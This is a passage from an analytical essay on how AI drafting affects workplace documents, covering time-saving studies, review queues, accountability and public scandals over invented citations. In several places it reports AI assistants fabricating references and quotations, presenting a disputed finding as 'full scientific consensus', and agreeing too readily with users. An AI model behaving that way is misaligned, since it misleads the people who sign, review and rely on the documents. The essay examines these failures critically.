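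Respondents also had to guess which work was AI-generated. Collins (2025), in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, reproduces the survey question, which asked how much of the work they had received in the past month they believed was AI-generated and also found unhelpful, low in quality or apparently low in effort. The question added that such work may have been "overly long, hard to read, fancy, or sounded different than normal". The answers therefore depend on whether recipients can recognise AI text, and the experienced police supervisors who judged reports without knowing their origin could not. Meyers and colleagues' experiments suggest that people think worse of work once they believe that AI was involved. Recipients may therefore blame AI for a dull report that a colleague wrote unaided. The opposite mistake also happens, and a bad AI report taken for a human one would be missing from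 the total.

The share of people who admit to sending workslop seems to depend heavily on how the question is worded. BetterUp reports that 53% of employees admit to sending it at least some of the time. Axios' article on the survey, *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds*, reports that 18% of people who use AI at work admitted sending AI content that was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality. The first figure is almost three times the second, presumably because they come from different questions or cut-offs.

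Collins's more basic objection is that the survey has no baseline. It has no questions about how long people spend fixing poor human work, and Collins writes that he has certainly spent more than two hours a month on this. It also has no questions about good AI-generated work, or about how much time respondents had saved by using AI themselves. Answers about only the bad documents people noticed can't show whether AI makes an organisation more or less productive. Collins also doubts that everyone answered carefully, because about 10% of respondents thought that receiving workslop made their colleagues seem more capable, intelligent or otherwise better.

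BetterUp also has a commercial interest in the result. In its publications, it attributes workslop to low trust and the wrong mindset, claims that trust within a team reduces it by 61%, and offers its coaching platform as the way to build trust and the right mindset. This doesn't make the numbers false, and a Stanford laboratory helped produce them, but it is a reason to be cautious about the most dramatic figure, especially since BetterUp also published the 20-minute figure that reduces it.

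### Surveys since then

The preprint *Workslop* describes what looks at first like a replication, a representative survey of 962 US desk workers in which 38% had received workslop and spent an average of 3.4 hours a month dealing with it. Osmonbekov presents it as a 2026 survey and the 3.4 hours as an increase from two hours the previous year. But the two figures can't show an increase, because the earlier one is per incident and the later one is per month.

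The preprint may even describe the original survey. Its abstract gives no survey date, and 52.7% of the preprint's respondents had sent workslop, compared with 53% in BetterUp's publications. The cost estimate also suggests this. If each affected employee dealt with one incident of 1 hour 56 minutes a month, a cost of $186 would imply pay of $96 an hour, or about $200,000 a year. If they spent 3.4 hours, it would imply about $55 an hour, which is more believable for an average desk worker.

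Employees who received workslop lose 3.4 hours a month, about 2% of their working time. Averaged over all employees, including the 60% who received none, the loss is about 0.8%. That loss matters, but AI would need to save each employee only about 20 minutes a week to offset it.

The same figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that 15.4% of the work people receive is workslop. A person who spends 3.4 hours a month at nearly two hours an incident has fewer than two incidents. If those were 15.4% of the work they received, they would receive about eleven pieces a month, fewer than many office workers receive in a day. Perhaps respondents counted only substantial documents, or perhaps many of the incidents took minutes. Either way, multiplying the 15.4% by the two hours would give an unreliable result.

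The same researchers collected new data by surveying nearly 2,300 workers and leaders in the US, Canada and the UK between September 2025 and March 2026, according to BetterUp's *Workslop*, a web page aimed at Canadian managers. Among Canadian desk workers, 44% had received workslop in the past month and 55% had sent some. This suggests that the US result wasn't a fluke of one sample, but the new figures also depend on what recipients believe. In a separate survey of leaders, 84% reported that AI saves them time, 6.5 hours a week on average. Those hours are also self-reported and come from different people than the hours lost to workslop, but they should be counted against those losses.

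The most useful independent evidence comes from Microsoft, which has reasons to want AI tools to look good. Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,534 of the company's employees in July and August 2026 for *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* One optional question asked what counts as good or bad practice when a co-worker uses AI on work that reaches you. In 187 of the 991 usable answers (18.9%), employees complained that AI moved work from the sender to the recipient.

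The question didn't mention extra work, so these people raised the problem themselves. That makes the 18.9% figure more persuasive than if the question had been leading, but it isn't a measure of how many people experience the problem, because others may have experienced it and written about something else. Only about one in ten of the invited employees responded, and people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. The survey also didn't measure how much time anyone lost. Still, most respondents use AI several times a day, so unfamiliarity with the tools is unlikely to explain the complaints.

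### Summaries, weaker writers and old bad memos

Readers can use AI too. If a model's summary cut each reader's extra time on the careless 90-minute memo from 25 minutes to five, the saving would last until the sixteenth reader instead of the third. AI summaries work well for long documents whose claims are reliable.

A summary doesn't make an unreliable claim more reliable, though. If the migration brief is wrong about the nine tables, a faithful summary will be wrong too. A reader could give an AI agent access to the code and have it count the tables, which might take less time than counting by hand. A claim that rests on a phone call with a client, or a judgement about which option is better, would be harder to check. Summaries can also introduce new problems. One of the Microsoft employees whom Choudhuri and colleagues interviewed asked for a summary and got "a totally new 9-page document".

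Authors and readers also waste effort when an author has a model expand five points into four pages and each reader has another model reduce them to five points again. The author could have sent the original points. Once readers rely on summaries, authors also lose evidence of the readers' effort. Some of the workers in Van Nuenen and colleagues' interviews let AI read research or follow meetings for them, and 65% of those whose interviews raised the issue did nothing to prevent the impression that they had paid attention themselves. An author who has checked every line may therefore not know whether anybody read the document.

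Another reply is that AI makes some documents easier to read. Fourie gives the example of a researcher with good data who needs three hours to write a publishable page in English, where a native speaker needs one. Reviewers still complain about her language. A model can remove most of these difficulties, and her readers can then judge her evidence without having to work out what her sentences mean. For her, polish becomes a better guide to quality, because her clumsy English had been hiding good work. Fourie acknowledges that studies of scientific manuscripts measure how much people write with AI, not whether their arguments are good.

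This is consistent with the complaints about workslop. The researcher knew what she wanted to tell her readers but lacked the English for it, whereas workslop comes from fluent writers who haven't thought through what they are sending. The same tool could easily shorten reading time for one document and lengthen it for another, and an average over both would hide the difference.

People wrote bad memos long before AI. Axios makes this point about its own story and calls consulting "ground zero for the overwrought slide deck". Collins suspects that people who produce slop with AI would have produced it anyway, and that the AI version may even be better. One of Choudhuri and colleagues' interviewees similarly said that a former colleague "would have just pushed in slop" even if he had been given AI.

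If Collins is right, AI adds little to the time that readers lose on each bad document, and the 20 minutes in BetterUp's write-up is consistent with that. But a careless writer who once needed a day to produce a bad report can now send several in a morning with AI, so readers will lose more time overall even if each report is slightly better than the old ones. To find out how much more, a survey would have to ask the same people about all the poor documents they receive, whether written by a person or by AI, and record both how many there are and how much time they take.

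## Documents large enough to need a team

A memo usually has one author, who can check all of it. An application to test a new drug or an assessment of climate research draws on dozens or hundreds of sources and several professions, so a team normally writes it and other people have to approve it. These documents take the longest to write without AI, so AI could save the most hours on them. They are also harder to check than memos totaling the same number of pages.

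One reason is that a long document is more likely to contain an error. If each claim in a draft has a 99% chance of being right, a memo with ten claims has a 90% chance of being free of errors, but a report with 200 claims has only a 13% chance. The report's checkers should expect about two errors, without knowing where they are. A few invented references can embarrass everyone who signed the document, as happened to Deloitte with a report for the Australian government.

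The sections also have to agree with one another. If a mine's water use appears in the sections on engineering, wildlife and cost, someone who corrects the figure in one has to correct it in the others. A document with ten sections has 45 pairs that could contradict each other, and one with 20 has 190. Doubling the number of sections roughly doubles the time needed to write them by hand but more than quadruples the time needed to compare every pair.

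No one on the team knows enough to check the whole document, so the person who prompts the model can't do all of the author's checking. Someone has to find the right specialists, brief them and wait for their answers. The GDPval tasks avoid most of these difficulties because a single expert could do each task.

Environmental impact statements, which US federal agencies often have to prepare before they approve a large project, are a good example. In *DraftNEPABench*, Acharya, Lakha and colleagues tested AI agents on 102 sections of such statements, averaging 1,266 words. They needed 19 specialists, with backgrounds from geology and radiation physics to anthropology and law, to write the instructions and marking schemes. The agents averaged between 8 and 14 minutes a section. AI judges marked the drafts from 1 to 5, where 3 means partly correct and 4 mostly correct. The best agent, Claude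 Code, averaged 4.5 for clarity but only 3.5 for accuracy.

The specialists estimated that agents could save one to five hours per subsection, or up to roughly 15% of drafting time, according to OpenAI, which worked on the test with a US government laboratory. If the five hours and the 15% describe the same subsection, it takes about 33 hours to draft, and the specialists would still have about 28 hours of work even though an agent can produce a version in minutes. The agents ran on 2025 models, so current ones would probably save more. But they drafted each section separately, so the test didn't measure the work of making a whole statement consistent.

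### Thirteen scientists and an ocean current

*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) follows a whole document from outline to final version. Over five weeks in late 2025, 13 climate scientists assessed the stability of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of ocean currents that carries heat across the Atlantic. They worked in an editor with an assistant, built on Google's Gemini models, that could draft, revise, search for papers and answer questions.

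The assistant wrote a 798-word outline, which the scientists expanded to 2,107 words. The assistant turned the expanded outline into a 3,475-word draft in six sections. The scientists divided the sections among themselves and more than doubled their length, and the assistant merged them into one report. Four of the scientists edited the merged version, which grew slightly to 7,918 words. The group went through 104 versions and logged 46 hours and 33 minutes.

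| Stage | Logged time | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Outline | 5 h 17 min | 11% |
| Six sections | 33 h 48 min | 73% |
| Merged report | 7 h 28 min | 16% |

The time varied greatly between sections. The introduction took half an hour and hardly changed in length. The section on whether the current has already slowed took nearly 15 hours and 30 versions, and its references rose from 7 to 31. The AI draft was almost good enough to use for the introduction, but only a starting point where the evidence was contested.

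Buck and colleagues compared the sentences in the draft with those in the final report. About 94% of the draft's sentences had a counterpart in the final report, while 58% of the final report's sentences had none in the draft. The researchers count that 58% as new human work.

The 94% figure overstates how much of the draft the scientists kept, because a sentence counts as kept if the final report has one on the same theme, even if the advice is different. For example, the draft recommended refining the statistical warning signs of a collapse to reduce false alarms. The scientists changed this to a recommendation to move beyond purely statistical signs and monitor physical ones, and the sentence still counted as kept. The 58% figure also overstates how much of the report they wrote themselves, because the assistant generated about 80% of the revisions, often on a scientist's instructions.

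The most important corrections were short. The draft claimed "full scientific consensus" that the circulation was weakening, which the scientists contradicted. They also lowered the confidence that humans had caused the weakening from medium to low, and added evidence that the current had been more stable than the draft implied. A policymaker could draw different conclusions from the two versions. An editor who confirmed that every reference existed would have missed the problem, because only someone who knew the research could see that the draft had presented a disputed finding as settled.

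### How much time the scientists saved

The scientists estimated that a comparable assessment would take 100 to 200 hours or more without AI, which is 2.1 to 4.3 times the logged time. But nobody wrote the same assessment without the assistant for comparison, and the scientists' estimates are not very consistent. In the survey, 31% thought the assistant had made the work more than ten times faster, which would mean at least 465 hours by hand.

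The logged time is also uncertain. The system stopped counting only after 15 minutes without activity, so the log may include some idle time. It could also miss work the scientists did elsewhere, such as proofreading on paper. If they would have needed 100 hours without AI, a little over four unlogged hours each, or less than an hour a week, would eliminate the saving. If they would have needed 200 hours, it would take nearly 12 unlogged hours each.

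Still, the assistant probably saved time. Even if the scientists did as much work outside the editor as inside it, the total would be 93 hours, slightly less than the lowest of their typical estimates. How much time it saved is unknown, because the count leaves out the work of collecting about 1,660 papers for the assistant to search and stops before any outside review. Most of the scientists thought the report needed only minor polish, but two thought it needed more work.

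The people who gave these estimates also co-wrote the paper, as did several Google DeepMind employees, including the lead author. Buck and colleagues disclose this and the lack of a control group, and they published the drafts so that others can inspect them. They also report that none of the scientists fully trusted the assistant, 31% found the work more mentally demanding with it, and 62% noticed it agreeing too readily with them. This is awkward in a team, because two scientists with opposite views could each get the assistant to agree with them.

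### The hundred-hour draft

Eser and colleagues reported a far larger saving on drug-application summaries. The time fell 97%, from an estimated 100 hours to 3.7 hours for one drug and 2.6 for another. The tool, made by the software company Weave, worked from 18,870 pages of study reports for the first drug and 11,425 for the second. Weave paid for the study jointly with Takeda, the drug company whose past applications supplied the material.

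The measured time ran from uploading the files to receiving a complete first draft. It did not include the earlier work of a regulatory writer and an AI engineer, who refined the prompts on five study reports from each application. It also did not include the expert revision the drafts still needed, which nobody timed. The estimate of 100 hours is the same for both drugs, although one had 65% more pages of source material.

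One experienced regulatory writer scored the drafts in seven categories, marking several criteria in each from 0 to 3. The two drafts earned 69.6% and 77.9% of the available points. Correctness scored above 89% throughout, but emphasis was weak. In the summaries of toxic effects, emphasis scored 6.7% for one drug and 37% for the other, because the drafts described the methods at length and covered the findings only briefly. Completeness in these summaries scored 32% and 59%.

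Eser and colleagues report no critical regulatory errors, which is hard to reconcile with the two examples of a critical error they had given in advance. One was a mistake about the highest dose at which a drug causes no observed harm, and the other was leaving out a mandatory analysis of the doses that the animals received. The drafts omitted this analysis every time, and they gave no-harm doses for laboratory experiments to which the concept doesn't apply. Perhaps the assessor thought that neither fault would have changed a regulator's view of the drug. There was only one assessor, and another might have disagreed.

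The drafts were also inconsistent, although Eser and colleagues argue that AI should help with consistency because sections by different writers vary in tone and terminology. The drafts used several names for the same compound and changed the order in which they listed species and doses. An expert would have to find these variations in drafts that were already far too long.

Even so, revision would have to take about 96 hours to cancel the whole saving, which seems unlikely. The drug company Merck's figures for clinical study reports, which describe a trial's methods and results, give a better idea of what to expect. McKinsey, which worked with Merck on its drafting tool, quotes a Merck scientist who was amazed to see a report appear in eight minutes. By Merck's own figures, a first draft that people have fully reviewed takes 80 hours, down from 180, according to Baser (2026), in *Faster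 but Not Truer, Part 2*. Compared with 180 hours, eight minutes is 1,350 times faster, but the reviewed draft is ready only 2.25 times faster.

Baser, a health-economics researcher at the City University of New York, collected such claims from across the drug industry. Companies reported time savings of 40% to 97% in regulatory writing, and every figure came from the company that sold or used the tool. None of the comparisons had a control group working at the same time. Companies know their own workflows well, so their figures may be right, but they are more likely to publicise a tool that worked than one that didn't.

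### Two researchers with the same brief

In *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review*, published by the UK government, Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues (2025) gave two junior researchers at the Behavioural Insights Team, a research organisation, the same instructions for reviewing the evidence on how the spread of new technology affects growth and productivity in the UK. One worked without AI, and the other used ChatGPT, Claude and two AI tools for finding academic papers. They worked separately in early 2024 and recorded their hours.

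| Stage | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for studies | 23 h | 16 h | −30% |
| Choosing which to include | 10 h | 14 h | +40% |
| Analysing each study | 34 h | 15 h | −56% |
| Writing the synthesis | 32.5 h | 18.5 h | −43% |
| Revising after comments | 18.25 h | 27 h | +48% |
| Total | 117.75 h | 90.5 h | −23% |

The AI-assisted draft was ready for comments after 63.5 hours and the draft written without AI after 99.5, a saving of 36%. Revising the AI-assisted review then took 8.75 hours longer than revising the other, which used up about a quarter of the time saved.

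The reviewers' comments help explain the extra revision. They found the AI-assisted draft stilted and repetitive, and one compared it to an "undergrad essay". It also tended to present findings separately, whereas the other review explained how the studies were related. The researcher without AI had spent 34 hours working through the studies and could draw on that knowledge while writing. The researcher with AI had summaries of individual papers and so had more work to do at the end to connect them. Earlier reading had a similar but smaller effect on study selection, which the researcher without AI did faster after having already opened many of the papers.

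Part of the time saved on searching may have come from considering fewer studies. The researcher with AI initially listed 35 studies and the other listed 77, so each listed study took 27 minutes with AI and 18 without. Even after subtracting the four hours that the first researcher spent choosing AI tools, the AI figure is 21 minutes. Egan and colleagues suggest that the AI summaries made irrelevant papers easier to reject, which would be an advantage, but a shorter list could also leave out something important.

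Egan and colleagues judged the finished reviews similar in quality. Each review identified six ways in which technology affects growth, and four of these were much the same. However, only four studies appeared in both reviews, out of about 20 in each. Eight of the 22 studies in the AI-assisted review dated from before 2010, compared with one of the 20 in the other. But the AI-assisted review had more studies focused on the UK, the subject of the question, with 11 compared with four.

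Only one person used each method, so the whole 23% could be a difference between the two researchers. The hours also leave out the time that senior staff at the Behavioural Insights Team and in government spent reading and commenting on both drafts. These readers knew which draft AI had helped to write, and several were more suspicious of it. To cancel the saving, they would have had to spend 27 more hours on that draft than on the other. That seems a lot for a review of 22 studies, but it is quite possible that they spent enough extra time to cancel part of the saving.

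The tools are now old, and some of their faults should be gone by now. The reviewers blamed the isolated findings partly on how little text the models could take in at once, and current models can take in far more. But the climate scientists used a much newer Gemini model and still complained that it tended to quote papers instead of combining them.

### Which hours shrink

AI saves the most time when someone has to extract the same kinds of information from a lot of text. In the UK comparison, the time spent analysing and synthesising the studies fell from 66.5 hours to 33.5, which is more than the net saving on the whole review. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping* reports that an AI model took about 10 hours to screen abstracts, judge the quality of studies and extract data, while human reviewers, who did everything twice, took about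 116.

These 10 hours don't include checking the results, which the researchers recommend. The model was right 92% of the time on average. Judging from the reported costs, the workflow covered about 34 articles, each with 22 quality questions and 23 items of data, or about 1,530 answers in total. If the average accuracy held throughout, about 120 answers would be wrong, and a checker would have to look through every answer to find them. Checking should still be much quicker than answering every question twice from scratch, but it would take far longer than the model's $15 cost suggests.

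Controlled evidence from 2026 also covers single stages. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), 13 clinical trial coordinators pulled details such as possible side effects out of trial protocols, the documents that set out how a trial will run. Each worked on one protocol with a spreadsheet AI had already filled in and on another with an empty one. They finished faster with AI, even counting the time they spent correcting its entries. Because the same people used both methods, the result can't simply reflect a difference between fast and slow workers, as it could in the UK comparison. But the coordinators didn't have to argue about the evidence, write a report or get approval.

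How much time a team saves depends on how much of the job consists of stages that AI speeds up. In health economics, Baser argues, most of the gains come from clerical tasks such as extracting data and assembling documents, while choosing the right comparison and defending the conclusions take as long as before. In the UK review, analysis and synthesis were 56% of the work, so halving the time they took saved a lot. In the climate assessment, the scientists spent most of their time expanding and correcting the sections.

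| Document | What got shorter | What got longer | What nobody timed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK evidence review | Analysis and synthesis, 66.5 to 33.5 h | Choosing studies, 10 to 14 h; revision, 18.25 to 27 h | Senior reviewers' work |
| Climate assessment | The whole report, from an estimated 100–200 h to 46.5 h | Unknown | Work outside the editor; outside review |
| Drug-application summaries | First draft, from an estimated 100 h to 3.7 and 2.6 h | Unknown | Prompt refinement; expert revision |
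| Merck's clinical study reports | Reviewed first draft, 180 to 80 h | Unknown | Later review and approval |

Some teams have found smaller benefits. Avis, Ball and colleagues tried AI tools on several kinds of evidence report between October 2024 and March 2025 (*AI and Rapid Evidence Reviews*). The tools helped researchers generate ideas and get to know a subject, but were less good at quickly producing information they could verify. This is compatible with the UK result, since a tool can shorten the early reading even if its output isn't reliable enough for the final report.

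### Waiting for approval

Working hours are only part of the time that a team-sized document takes. The climate scientists' 46.5 hours would fill little more than one person's working week, but the project lasted five weeks. Other documents spend much longer in review. Certara (2024), which sells regulatory writing software, estimates that writing a clinical study report takes about 120 hours over four weeks. Getting from the final trial data to an approved report takes 83 days on average.

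If the four weeks are part of the 83 days, a tool that wrote a perfect report instantly would still leave 55 days. Cutting the writing period by 56%, the same percentage as the cut in Merck's hours, would bring the total down to about 67. Drafting takes a slightly larger share in older figures from *Effective authoring of clinical study reports*. Between 2008 and 2013, the first draft of a moderately complex report took an average of 16.9 working days, and getting from there to the final version took another 25.7, with a range from 3 to 120. Cutting the first stage by 97% would shorten the whole process by 38% if the second stage took no longer than before. If revising the AI draft made the second stage about two-thirds longer, the report would be finished no earlier.

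A saving of 38% would still be worth having. Drug companies can't finish some summaries until the last animal studies arrive, and Eser and colleagues describe the writing that follows as a bottleneck. When everybody is waiting for a draft, each day AI saves on it lets the next step start a day sooner.

The chief executive of the software company Tailscale, who blogs as apenwarr, proposes a rule of thumb in *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower* (2026) that each layer of review makes work take about ten times as long. In his example, a bug fix that takes 30 minutes to write takes five hours once a colleague has to review it, about a week if a team of architects has to approve the design first, and a quarter of a year if another team has to schedule the work. Nearly all of this time is spent waiting. He admits that there is no theory behind the rule, and it doesn't fit the clinical study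 reports, which took about two and a half to three times as long with review and approval as with drafting alone.

His argument about AI doesn't depend on the exact number. An AI tool might do a week's project in a couple of hours, but the result is too big to review at once. The author has to split it into pieces and get each one reviewed separately, and somebody will probably question the overall design, which means another meeting. The project ends up taking a week again. A long AI-drafted report could lose its time savings in the same way if specialists review their chapters one after another, though it would lose less if they can all work at the same time.

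AI can even lengthen the queue. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, documents arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to review. If a review takes $s$ hours on average and reviews fill a share $\rho$ (the Greek letter rho) of the reviewer's working time, the average document waits

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,s$$

hours before the reviewer starts on it. Suppose a reviewer needs five hours per document and spends 80% of the working week on reviews. The average wait is then 20 working hours. If AI drafts take 10% longer to review, each review takes 5.5 hours, reviews fill 88% of the week, and the wait doubles to about 40 hours. An author who saved 15 hours of writing would then get approval about six hours later than before. If reviews took 25% longer, they would fill the whole week and the queue would keep growing.

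The model assumes that the reviewer keeps reading just as carefully. Skimming would shorten the queue but let more errors through.

Organisations often respond to such errors by adding another reviewer, but apenwarr, drawing on the quality expert W. E. Deming, argues that people check less carefully when they know somebody else will check too. If two reviewers each caught 90% of the errors, only 1% would remain. If both relax and catch only 70%, 9% remain, which is barely better than the 10% one careful reviewer would leave, and the document has to wait in two queues instead of one.

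## Who answers for an AI-drafted document

AI drafting makes it less clear who has checked what, which can lead each reviewer to check less carefully. When a colleague writes a report, a reviewer who doubts a figure can ask that person where it came from. With an AI draft, the author may think of the model as the writer and rely on the reviewers to check the text. The reviewers may assume that the author has verified the facts, as authors normally do, and read only for tone and argument. The person who signs the document sees that several colleagues have approved it. If a client later questions a sentence, the signer may discover that no person wrote it or checked it.

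This can happen without anyone being lazy. In Lijo's example, the best check of a draft with a 10% chance of an error takes 12.3 minutes and cuts that chance to 0.85%, too low to justify another minute of checking. By the same formula, a reviewer who believes a colleague has already done this check should do none. If two reviewers each believe this about the other, the document goes out with the full 10% chance of an error. At ten hours per escaped error, the average loss is 60 minutes per document. If one of them had done the check, the loss would have been about 18 minutes: 12.3 for the check, 0.9 for repairs and 5.1 for missed errors.

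Those numbers are only an illustration, but they show how much can depend on a false belief about who has checked a document. Authors often do nothing to correct that belief. In Lockey and Gillespie's survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, 66% of employees who use AI had relied on its output without evaluating it, 61% had avoided revealing when they used it, and 55% had passed off AI-generated material as their own. A reviewer who receives such a draft has every reason to think that a colleague wrote it and knows where the figures came from.

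The survey can't show what share of documents go out unchecked, because someone who skipped one check counts the same as someone who never checks. Fewer than half the employees had received any training or policy guidance on AI. Lockey and Gillespie report that people with more training make fewer errors, though careful people may be more likely to seek training.

### Responsibility without authority

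Someone who has to sign an AI draft is in a position that David Woods described in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985). Woods imagined a computer consultant that asks its user for data and then offers a solution. The user is responsible for the outcome and may in principle overrule the machine, but in practice can only accept or reject its solution. Woods called this a double bind and expected people to respond badly in one of two ways. Some would always reject the machine's answer, perhaps by finding grounds to call it unreliable. Others would give up their own judgement because the consequences of wrongly overruling the machine would be too serious for them.

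Woods pointed out that people who refer a problem to a human specialist usually hand over both authority and responsibility. An author can't hand over both to a model. Tate and Yang, in *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, note that the law treats AI tools as property, which can't owe anyone a duty, so a person or organisation always has to answer for the result. Feigh describes verification as an attempt to regain authority over something one has partly delegated.

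The bind is less severe for a memo than for Woods's imaginary consultant, because a reviewer can rewrite one paragraph and keep the rest. It gets worse as the document gets longer and the deadline gets closer. A reviewer who rejects a 100-page draft the day before it is due will miss the deadline. Woods considers whether users could protect themselves by working out their own answer and comparing it with the machine's. For a document, that means writing it without the AI, which takes all the time the AI was supposed to save. He also quotes a complaint that chip-design software leaves five wires unconnected for the engineer to fix, and that the engineer, who doesn't know why the program put anything where it did, has to rethink the whole problem.

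Woods's article is mostly theory, although he cites earlier observations of the same problem with other decision aids and with automated factory controls. He advised treating a machine's output as evidence that helps a person decide, not as a finished solution to approve. Two years earlier, in *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) had warned that automating an industrial process could add to its human operators' problems.

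### The A$440,000 report

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients, for example by pausing their payments. The contract was worth about A$440,000, and the department published the report in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found errors in the report and, according to Fortune (2025), alerted the press.

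On 22 August, a journalist sent the department a list of suspicious references. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary, forwarded it to Deloitte and demanded an answer the same day. Rishniw's *Urgent response requested* (2025) lists two books by the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford, who had confirmed that neither existed. An article by Carolyn Adams also seemed not to exist. Another article, by Terry Carney, had the wrong title, and the academic who complained thought it didn't support Deloitte's argument.

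Deloitte at first treated the errors as clerical. Emails in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *TCF Assurance Review* (2025) show that the firm planned to tell the press that a few titles "did not fully match the corresponding sources". That evening it assured the department that the errors were confined to footnotes and the reference list, and it supplied replacements. The report had cited one of Crawford's nonexistent books in six footnotes, for passages from page 45 to page 125. Deloitte replaced all six citations with one chapter she had co-written. It replaced Adams's missing article on social security with a real one on the structure of the Australian Information Commissioner's office.

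Deloitte had to look for new sources, which suggests that the claims came first and the references were added later. If somebody had written the claims from sources they had read, Deloitte could have cited those sources.

Five days after Deloitte's assurance, the journalist wrote again about an error in the main text. The report misspelled a federal judge's name and quoted the judge from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that had no such paragraphs. The department then went through the references one by one and marked more than 40 entries for review. Many of the faults were trivial, such as a wrong year, but the department couldn't find several of the papers.

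Deloitte (2025) explained the cause in a letter to the Department of Finance on 2 September. At the end of the project, its team had used ChatGPT and an in-house AI tool to shorten a summary of the court case and to complete and format the citations. The team had given the AI its full list of sources, and every member had received training that stressed reviewing AI output against the source material. The team's review corrected some errors but missed others.

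Rishniw objected that nobody had told her department AI was the cause, although Deloitte's letter claimed otherwise. She noted that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. She asked Deloitte to refund the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the fee. CFO Dive reported that Deloitte refunded it.

The department had agreed to a separate use of AI, to analyse the system's computer code, and the corrected report disclosed it. Rudge concluded from this that AI had done the core analysis and that nobody could trust the recommendations (Tadros and Karp, 2025, *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*). In its letters, Deloitte traced the errors to the two jobs at the end, which suggests a narrower fault. But this is the firm's own account, and a source told Tadros and Karp that an internal review had blamed human error without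 deciding whether staff had misused AI.

Deloitte and the department maintain that the recommendations stand. They may be right, since the review was based largely on code and interviews. But if Deloitte could delete more than a dozen references without changing any of the recommendations, those references never supported them.

### Which checks failed

| Who checked | When | What they found | What they missed |
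|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's team | Before delivery | Some errors in the AI's output | The invented works and court quotation |
| The department | 1 July 2025, three days before delivery | Nine faulty links, one missing page number and two misplaced ones | Probably the same |
| Rudge and a journalist | August 2025 | The invented works and quotation | Many smaller errors |
| The department | After the first complaint | More than 40 references to review | Unknown |
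| Deloitte's risk office | September 2025 | Errors in footnotes and in the court summary | Errors that needed a further update in February 2026 |

The department's check in July came closest to preventing the failure. An official tried the links in the draft's footnotes, found that three led to missing pages, and listed these among "formatting issues". This was an understandable conclusion, since broken links are also common in reports that people write. But checking links can't catch an invented book whose footnote has no link. If the invented works were already in that draft, the official missed them while dealing with web addresses that contained a stray space.

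Deloitte's explanation of its review changed. In September, the firm said its review had missed some errors. In October, Deloitte (2025) apologised, and its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, wrote that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both accounts would fit a review in which people read the text but didn't open the sources.

The partner responsible for the report was leaving Deloitte by December, according to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), which doesn't name the person. The department's secretary told senators she believed Deloitte had disciplined staff. The Department of Finance wrote to every federal agency that had engaged the firm in the past year to ask about its work. A further corrected version replaced the report on 3 February 2026, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework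 Assurance Review* (2025) page.

The AI could have saved only a little time. Suppose that formatting each of the report's 141 footnotes by hand would have taken five minutes, or nearly 12 hours in all, and that an hour of a consultant's time costs A$250. The AI then saved at most about A$2,900, and the refund was 33 times as much. This comparison applies the break-even error cost in dollars instead of minutes. Ignoring any damage to its reputation, a firm would save money as long as fewer than one report in 33 led to such a refund.

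A large firm could well stay under that rate, because the refund covers only part of the loss. The academic, the journalist, the officials who checked the references and the senators who held hearings also spent time on the errors, and the firm didn't pay for most of that time.

### Failures that outsiders found in 2026

In June 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published new rules for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. Every recipient would have to teach "body literacy", which the department described as an understanding of how a healthy body works. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that five of the seven citations supporting this requirement were faulty. Two of the articles did not exist. The other three were attributed to real authors, but the journals named had never published the articles. Plaintiffs in a lawsuit found similar articles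 by the same authors, but these didn't support the department's claims. The department had cited one on adolescents' decisions, but it was about infection rates among adults with several sexual partners.

Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, had checked each citation and described the results in a sworn statement. On 19 August, Judge Christopher Cooper wrote that such references were "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". This was not a finding that officials used AI, and people can also invent or garble references. *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) partly granted the plaintiffs' request and barred the department from applying the policy until a final ruling.

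The faulty citations mattered more here than in the Deloitte report because they were on a subject where the department needed evidence and had little. By law, three-quarters of the grant money has to go to programmes that rigorous evaluation has proven effective, and the department conceded in its own notice that standards for teaching body literacy were nearly absent nationwide. Better citation checking would have exposed the lack of evidence but couldn't have supplied what was missing.

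Also in June, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG withdrew a report on companies' use of AI agents after the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others objected that its published claims about them were untrue (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, attributed the errors to AI.

In a Canadian case, it was unclear who could be held to account. Deloitte produced a C$1.6 million health workforce plan for Newfoundland and Labrador. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, reported that the plan cited fake studies under the names of real researchers. A resident, Chris Bruce, complained to the province's accounting regulator. In May 2026, the regulator replied that it couldn't investigate because the contract was with Deloitte Inc., a consulting business, and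 only Deloitte LLP was a registered accounting firm. Brake (2026), in *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report*, quotes Bruce's objection that the plan carried only the name "Deloitte", which both businesses share. The health department stands by the plan because the fake citations did not affect its forecasting model.

In all these cases the error reached publication, and somebody outside the organisation found it. That partly reflects how such errors come to light. Anyone can search for a book title, and an opposing lawyer or a misdescribed bank has a strong reason to look. The climate scientists' draft that claimed "full scientific consensus" contained a worse error than a misnamed journal, but only a specialist would have noticed it in print. Public scandals are therefore a poor guide to which faults escape most often, and they cannot show how common such faults are, since nobody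 reports on the documents that turned out fine.

### Who does the rework

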